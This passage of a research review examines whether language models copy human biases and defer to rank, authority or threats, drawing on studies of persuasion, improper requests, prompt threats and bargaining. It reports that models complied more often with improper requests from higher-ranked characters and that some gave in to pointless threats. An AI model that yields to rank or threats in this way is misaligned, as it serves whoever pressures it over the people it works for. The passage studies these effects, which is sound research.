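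On average, the models predicted that people would report about half of the crimes, but answered that they themselves would report more than 90 percent. They also judged reporting to be right in more than 90 percent of cases. The models predicted that fewer people would report a crime when the offender had a closer relationship with the witness, but their own answers changed much less with the relationship. In one case, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend who had broken into a house, but that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

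This is what we would expect from a system that represents people's loyalty without acting on it. It is also evidence that a model can predict a human tendency without sharing it to the same degree. Loyalty to a friend may not be a bias, but the same comparison can be made for any human tendency.

However, the experiment would have missed a small effect of the human bias on the models' own answers. Those answers were so close to 100 percent that they had little room to vary. The question about people was also in a separate prompt, so nothing reminded the models of human behaviour when they answered for themselves. And models answering "Do you report?" are describing their own behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar found they do unreliably.

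It is also unclear how accurate the forecasts were, because the study has no data on what people would actually do. Four people checked 80 of the scenarios, but they judged whether each crime should be reported. A comparison of differently trained versions of the open model OLMo suggests that post-training affects the gap between what a model predicts people will do and what it judges to be right. Developers may therefore have trained at least part of this gap into the models.

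Hou also tested models on both prediction and choice, in tasks that measure skill. In one, a player can uncover hidden payoffs before taking a route. Qwen3.5-4B uncovered an average of 15.5 payoffs and earned more than the other six open models, but predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess. Laya ranked second at predicting people but earned nothing, because it stopped immediately every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people had to pay for each payoff they uncovered and the models didn't. Stopping was also listed first, and some models may have favoured the first option.

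When a model's forecasts and choices agree, its own choice may have influenced the forecast, as when a judge who prefers tall speakers assumes the rest of the panel does too. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Students who agree to carry an advertising board around campus tend to expect more of their fellow students to agree than students who refuse do. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) adapts the original experiments for language models, with the model both making a choice and estimating other people's choices on the same questions. Yechiam and Tarabeih's method could show whether the choice influences the forecast or the reverse if it also collected forecasts from the models.

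### Newer models and close decisions

Newer models less often choose the option that is worth less on average in simple gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini took 53.6 percent of the gambles that were worth less on average than the sure amount offered instead, while GPT-5.2 took 2.6 percent. When the gamble was worth more, GPT-5.2 took it 99.2 percent of the time. When the two options were worth the same, it took the gamble in 27.8 percent of trials. Preferring the sure amount doesn't lower the average payoff in those cases, so it isn't a mistake, but other influences could still affect the choice there.

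Evidence conflicts on whether models become less human-like as they improve. *Sparks of Rationality* links reasoning before an answer to more consistent choices and weak loss aversion. But Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions of preference, although the advanced large models were often rational on questions about what is true. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested resembled people in their attitudes to risk and in how they weighted probabilities.

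Context still affects recent models' choices when there is no clearly correct answer, as in some shopping decisions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A short introduction presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical need. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

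Much of this may be good service, since the expensive jam is probably a better recommendation for a shopper who describes the purchase as a treat. The payment method is less relevant, but paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised the share of expensive choices by 36 percent, though the shopper kept any unspent money either way. People react to similar changes, so this looks more like an inherited bias. However, the models didn't seem to choose in quite the same way as people. In theory, thinking of a purchase as a pleasure should make a shopper care more about quality and less about price, but only 26 percent of the combinations of model and introduction showed both changes.

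Sun and colleagues didn't describe a human bias to the models, so their experiment doesn't measure whether a described bias enters a model's own choices. But it helps explain when that is likely. The effect they found was largest when the choice was close, and shrank as the models became more certain. Earlier purchases in the same prompt also influenced a later, neutrally introduced choice. If a model is asked to forecast a panel's vote and then choose a winner in the same conversation, the forecast could similarly affect its choice, even if the model would answer the two questions quite differently in separate conversations.

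In the coin-toss experiment, the description of people affected GPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5 than when the bet was even, although refusing the $5 bet gave up $0.50 on average and refusing the even bet cost nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that copying is strongest when the model doesn't already lean strongly toward one option, and GPT-4o already tended to refuse the even bet. A described bias should therefore have the most influence in such cases, even if one option is objectively better.

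The effect also depended on the format of the answers. In the main coin-toss experiment, the agents decided on each bet separately. When GPT-4o decided on all six together, the description of people clearly changed its decisions only on the even bet. Seeing the whole series may have made it obvious that a $2 loss and a $5 loss were both worth risking for $6. The paper calls this a repeat of its second study, but the bets come from the third.

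These findings suggest how a foundation might accidentally let a panel's bias affect who wins its prize. It could paste the panel's past votes into the prompt and ask "Who gets the prize?", without saying whether it wanted a prediction or a judgment. If the two finalists were almost equal by its criteria, following the panel would seem to do little harm. To avoid this, the foundation could leave out the votes and ask explicitly for a judgment on merit. Having the system assess several prizes together might also help, as it did with the coin tosses, but this is less certain because comparing people made GPT-4 more biased in the tests by Bai and colleagues.

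## Whether models defer to status, authority and threats

In the tests with currencies and coin tosses, models read about how other people behave. In other experiments, the model deals directly with an imposing agent, such as a conversation partner who outranks it or a user who threatens to shut it down. These experiments are closer to the case of the tall speaker because the cue is rank or a threat. But most of them also give the model a character to play, which makes it hard to tell whether the model itself tends to defer or is only acting as the character would.

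### Conversations between unequal ranks

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models hold conversations between a superior and a subordinate. They used 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest, and gave each character a short description. Human judges checked a sample and saw a difference in rank in 96.5 percent of the pairs.

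In one test, a character tried to persuade another who disagreed, sometimes as the superior and sometimes as the subordinate. Each conversation opened with two turns from an existing collection of persuasive dialogues, and the models continued from there. GPT-5 then judged whether the listener was persuaded. In a second test, one character made an improper request that a model ought to refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied, even in part.

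| Model | Persuaded by subordinate → by superior | Complied with subordinate → with superior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 26.6% | 7.0% → 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% → 30.9% | 8.1% → 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% → 24.7% | 6.4% → 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% → 18.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% → 23.2% | 6.1% → 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% → 18.2% | 5.2% → 7.4% |

Superiors were 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more persuasive, and their improper requests succeeded 2.0 to 3.7 points more often. These effects are small compared with the obedience Milgram found in people, but all twelve differences are in the same direction. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts only about 80 percent of the time, so the percentages are rough.

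Some figures also differ between the paper's tables. Llama 3.1 70B has a persuasion gap of 1.6 points in the main results, but in a breakdown by stage of the conversation its gap is 5.6 points at the start and 5.2 at the end. GPT-4.1's gap is 3.7 points in one table and about 6 in the other. These differences bear on Vijjini and colleagues' conclusion that larger models show less authority bias. In the main results, the gap falls from 6.1 points in the small Llama to 1.6 in the large one, but in the breakdown it hardly falls. Results for two other models do support the conclusion, as the gap is smaller in the larger versions of both Qwen (1.8 points, down from 4.7) and Mistral (3.3, down from 4.1).

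The gap is also hard to interpret as deference because the listener changes along with the speaker. The principal tries to persuade the teacher in one set of conversations, and they switch roles in the other. Subordinates may have yielded more easily, or superiors may have been more stubborn, and the comparison can't separate the two. Separating them would require a third set of conversations in which speakers of different ranks try to persuade a listener of fixed rank.

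### Telling a model not to defer

Vijjini and colleagues also defined authority bias in the prompt and told the models to show a high degree of it, a low degree or none. When told to show none, GPT-5 was persuaded by superiors in 1.8 percent of conversations and by subordinates in 1.6 percent. The gap almost vanished, but GPT-5 now rarely accepted arguments from anyone, whereas an unbiased listener would still accept good ones. Superiors succeeded about 16 percent more often than subordinates before the instruction and about 12 percent more often after it. The second figure is very uncertain because so few attempts succeeded, but it gives no sign that GPT-5 had learned to ignore rank in particular. GPT-5's compliance with improper requests also fell, to 0.3 percent or less for both ranks, which is desirable whoever is asking.

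The small open models changed much less. When they were told to show no authority bias, Llama 3.1 8B still had a gap of 4.9 points and Qwen 2.5 7B had a gap of 4.4 points.

Asking for a high degree of authority bias had almost no effect on any of these three models. GPT-5's gap stayed at 2.5 points. This is a little surprising if the models were deliberately acting out the deference they associate with a junior job, because they would then probably have been able to exaggerate it when asked. GPT-4.1, for example, greatly exaggerated status quo bias when Pilli and Nallur told it to be susceptible to biases.

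A second set of measurements also counts against a simple acting explanation. Among people, leaders tend to use "we" more and "I" less than others in their group. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reproduced this pattern most strongly. In GPT-4.1's conversations, "we" and similar words made up 3.7 percent of what superiors said and 2.9 percent of what subordinates said. Qwen and Phi showed no such difference, yet they had two of the three largest persuasion gaps. So the models that best imitated how people of different rank talk did not defer the most, at least on the main figures. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six models.

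In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the effects to models copying the dynamics of real conversations. The paper offers some evidence that the effects come from pretraining. It compares versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B trained on examples of good answers with versions trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. The persuasion gap was 3.4 and 3.8 points in the Mistral versions and 2.7 and 2.9 in the OLMo versions, so preference training evidently didn't create the effect. But both versions of each model had already learned to follow instructions from example answers, and the study includes no model fresh from pretraining, so training on example answers could still be responsible.

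### A senior expert and a junior trainee

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted a simpler task from a 1972 experiment on people by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Two models read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's rank, saw both ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's. He ran about 500 trials for each arrangement, pairing GPT-4.1-nano either with another copy of itself or with an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

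| First and second model | Ranks | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

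The labels alone produced a 35-point gap in deference between identical copies. Calling one copy a senior expert and team leader lowered its deference by 18 points compared with equal ranks, and calling the other a junior trainee raised its deference by 15.

When GPT-3.5-turbo was paired with a model of different ability, it deferred in 74 to 78 percent of trials regardless of its label. When it was labelled the senior partner, the other model also deferred about three-quarters of the time, so the label did not create a hierarchy in its favour. Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh labels, and suggests that the models can to some degree implicitly detect which of them is more capable.

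His own figures make that explanation doubtful. When no ranks were given, the stronger model deferred in 75.8 percent of trials and the weaker in 75.4 percent. If they had recognised which was more capable, the stronger one should have deferred less. A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model probably give the same first rating more often than two different models do. A model can move towards its partner only when their first ratings differ, so the copies would have lower rates even if they were equally deferential. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been yielding in nearly every disagreement already, so a junior label could hardly make it yield more often. That wouldn't explain why the senior label failed to make it firmer, but an older model may be worse at acting on such labels.

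Barkett concludes that models respond much more to explicit directions about authority than to the signs from which people infer status. In a pilot, he gave the partners different credentials and expertise, much as experiments on people do, and found a gap of only 6 points, which could easily have been chance. The 35-point gap appeared after he rewrote the prompts to assign a hierarchy and specify whose judgment took precedence, so a model that gave way was doing what its instructions required.

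### How much a partner's opinion deserves

Some deference would be correct in Barkett's task even without instructions. Suppose two judges make independent errors around the right rating, and call the variance of one judge's own errors a and of the partner's errors b. The most accurate combined rating gives the partner's opinion a weight of

a / (a + b).

Two equally reliable judges who disagree should each move halfway to the other's rating. If the senior judge's errors have half the variance of the junior judge's, the junior should move two-thirds of the way to the senior's rating, and the senior should move one-third of the way to the junior's. Both should move whenever they disagree, and rank should affect only how far each moves.

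By this standard, the senior copy's behaviour is stranger than the junior's. Its partner was the same model and just as reliable, so a different rating was useful information, but the senior label made the copy ignore it more often. A junior label could reasonably make a model change its rating by more, but Barkett's main measure records only whether the rating changed. The two copies' errors are probably not fully independent, so the second opinion is less valuable, but it would still help average out random variation between runs.

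The film reviews came with a record of whether the reviewer liked the film, so one could also check whether deferring made ratings more accurate. Deference that improved accuracy would look like sound inference. If models moved towards the senior's rating just as readily when it was the less accurate of the two, and had enough information to detect this, they would be giving the seniority label more weight than it deserved.

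### Role, inference or bias

Vijjini's persuasion results could come from a bias in the models' own decisions, but enactment or inference could also explain them. The models were playing teachers and lab technicians, and people in those jobs often defer to their superiors. The topics also matched the jobs, with lab directors arguing about science and head coaches about sport. A director may well know more about science than a technician, so the technician has some reason to listen.

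The improper requests leave less room for inference from rank, since a high rank doesn't make such a request acceptable. It also matters less here whether the model is playing a part or deciding for itself. If it writes something it should have refused to write, the text is the same in both cases, and a developer would want to prevent both.

Following instructions is enough to explain the gap between the identical copies in Barkett's main experiment. The models may also have recognised the set-up, since their training text almost certainly included research on status, perhaps even the 1972 experiment. Barkett notes that his design can't rule out this possibility.

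Three changes would separate these explanations better. The first is to remove the role, so that the model answers as its ordinary assistant self and reads opinions from two people, with no instruction about whose should count. Wang and colleagues' exam questions came close to this, since they appealed to research without giving the model a role. But a reader who doesn't know the answer has reason to give weight to research, so the influence they measured before training may be mostly inference.

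That is why the partner's title should also be irrelevant to the task. In Berger's experiment, military rank influenced people's judgments of what they saw, although it had no bearing on how well anyone could see. Barkett deliberately made the senior partner an expert in the task instead. A test of bias would use an irrelevant title again, for example by having the model rate film reviews with an admiral as its partner.

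The third change is to swap only the labels, so the same argument comes from the admiral in half the runs and a cadet in the other half. Vijjini's exchange of roles could also change the quality of the arguments, because the models wrote the rest of each conversation in character, and a model playing a principal may argue better than one playing a teacher.

Suppose, with invented figures, that rank shifts a model's answers by 6 points when it plays a subordinate, by 4 points when it has no role and the title is relevant, and by 1 point when it has no role and the title is irrelevant. If the effects add up, the role accounts for 2 points, the title's relevance accounts for 3, and the remaining 1 point is bias. Some of the 3 points may also be bias, if the model overrates what the title is worth. A tester could check this by giving the higher-ranked and lower-ranked person the same record,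 such as being right in 70 percent of similar cases. The title would then add no information, so its effect should disappear.

To find out whether the remaining bias was a leak, the tester would also have to change how much the model expects people to defer to admirals, as in the grant example, and see whether the model's own answers changed with its forecast. Neither Vijjini nor Barkett asked the models for forecasts.

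### Threats attached to a question

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They added a threat or an offer to 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran every version of each question 25 times. The threats included punching the model, reporting it to HR, kicking a puppy and replacing the model if it made a single mistake. The offers went up to a trillion dollars.

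Meincke and colleagues found that adding threats and other texts to a question had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. They compared eight added texts with the plain question in five models, making 40 comparisons for each set of questions. About two of the 40 should pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Five did on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, mostly in the two Gemini models. The threat to replace the model was written as an email, and it lowered accuracy partly because the Gemini models replied to the email instead of answering the question. The largest improvement, nearly 10 points in one model, came from a long story that combined a mother's cancer treatment, a murdered predecessor and a billion-dollar reward, so it can't be attributed specifically to the threat.

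Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. With 25 runs per version and thousands of comparisons, chance alone would produce some swings of about that size.

In a newer test, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) found larger effects in some models. They gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, worded in seven tones. The threatening versions included lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Compared with neutral wording, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4 to 71.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 70.9 to 64.2 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose 1.3.

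Fear of a dangerous user seems a poor explanation for these differences. Extravagant flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score more than threats did, to 60.5 percent, and GPT-5-nano also did worse when the user was very rude but made no threats. Several of the threats also contained insults, so the effect of the threats alone is unclear. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that GPT-5-nano treats hostile wording as a possible attempt at misuse and diverts effort to checking for it, but they could not inspect the model's internals. The milder effects of rudeness also vary by model. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), models did better with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons, and tone affected GPT and Llama models more than Gemini.

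Both threat studies measure distraction or effort better than deference. The user threatens the model with consequences for a wrong answer, but the model is supposed to answer correctly anyway, so a model that gave in completely and one that ignored the threat would produce the same answer. A test of deference would need the user to demand something the model should not give, such as a high mark for a bad essay.

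### Threats that demand a concession

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied threats of this second kind. Their models decided whether to give in on behalf of someone else. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. For comparison, they wrote pointless threats into the same scenarios, in which the threatener would do something that didn't affect the victim, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

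If we assume for illustration that the listing costs $500, the rumours would cost David $2,000 and there is a 40 percent chance that the company will carry out its threat, refusing costs him 0.4 × $2,000 = $800 on average. Paying is cheaper, as long as it doesn't encourage further demands. If the company threatens to bake pizzas instead, he should never pay, because refusing costs him nothing even though the demand is still phrased as a threat.

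In preliminary runs, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong ones for their time, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. This is the most direct sign so far that models yield to something that only looks like a threat, since they were making their own decisions and not playing a frightened character. But the paper is about something else and mentions the finding only in passing, without figures. The models it studied, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old.

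Giving in to a strange threat may also reflect an inference. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, human writing probably contains few pointless threats. If someone in a story demands $100 or else he will bake nine extremely salty loaves, the reader assumes that the victim has some reason to fear this. A model could make the same assumption. Some models also took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it. One could test whether models assume a hidden harm by adding that the victim doesn't care what the threatener bakes. If a model still paid, it would be reacting to the form of the threat rather than to a harm it had inferred.

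For their main experiments, the researchers added explicit instructions not to give in to pointless threats. They also tested a three-step procedure meant to make agents respond to one kind of threat exactly as they would to another. A model detects the first kind of threat, rewrites it as a more ordinary one in a fresh conversation, and then decides what to do in a third conversation that contains only the rewritten version. A foundation could similarly have one model strip titles, boasts and threats from proposals before another model judges them, though nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces deference.

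### A dominant manner in negotiation

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an analysis of a large competition between AI negotiators, found that dominant agents gained more points when they reached a deal, though they created less value together with their partners. Counting only completed deals makes tough negotiators look more successful than they are, because it leaves out the talks they cause to fail. Among the buyers studied by Luca and colleagues, for example, the happy ones drew smaller concessions than the angry ones but closed the most deals.

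Dominant agents in the competition also hedged less and seem to have used the conversation to extract information. Their extra points may therefore have come from better tactics rather than from their partners' tendency to submit. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to vary it while keeping every offer and argument the same.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose experiments that would partly test whether a partner's manner affects an AI agent's decisions. They would set each agent's warmth and dominance on a scale and pair agents at every combination of levels. Research on people predicts that dominance invites submission, but they list whether this holds between negotiators as an open question. They expect AI agents to keep to their assigned personality better than people do, even against a hostile partner, because agents have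 no emotions to upset them. But an agent can stay in character and still concede more to an angry partner, so a stable personality wouldn't show that its decisions are unaffected.

### Size and dominance in pictures

Unlike text-only models, vision-language models can process images of a speaker, so they could in principle react to size and faces as people do. Researchers have begun to study related judgments. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) applies the psychology of first impressions to one such model. *VIGNETTE* (2025) tests how three models perceive people in images and what they decide about them, across traits that include nationality, ability and appearance. The models identified people and their activities more accurately when the people looked athletic or healthy than when they had a skin condition or wore glasses.

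*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) provides the nearest evidence on bodies. It compares models' responses to images of people in various occupations who differ in features such as body type, age or tattoos. All the models used the fewest words associated with competence for images of obese and old people. Three models also used fewer such words for tattooed men than for other groups. A person's body can therefore affect how a model describes their ability, even when it has little to do with the job. But obesity is a different cue from height or strength, and here the larger body counted against the person. These results also concern descriptions, and a model that describes someone as less competent may not refuse to hire them.

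No one appears to have published a test of whether a person's height, strength or dominant-looking face changes a vision-language model's decision about something unrelated. The effect of physical imposingness, the cue in the prize example, is therefore largely untested in AI systems.

The materials for such a test already exist. Oosterhof and Todorov's computer model can make the same face look more or less dominant, and photographs like those used by Sell and colleagues come with measurements of each person's strength. A researcher could attach two versions of a face to equally good research proposals, swap them between runs, and ask an AI model in separate conversations which person looks more dominant, which one a panel would choose and which one should get the prize. If the model identified the more dominant face and predicted that the panel would favour it, but gave the prize to each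 version equally often, it would be predicting the bias without acting on it.
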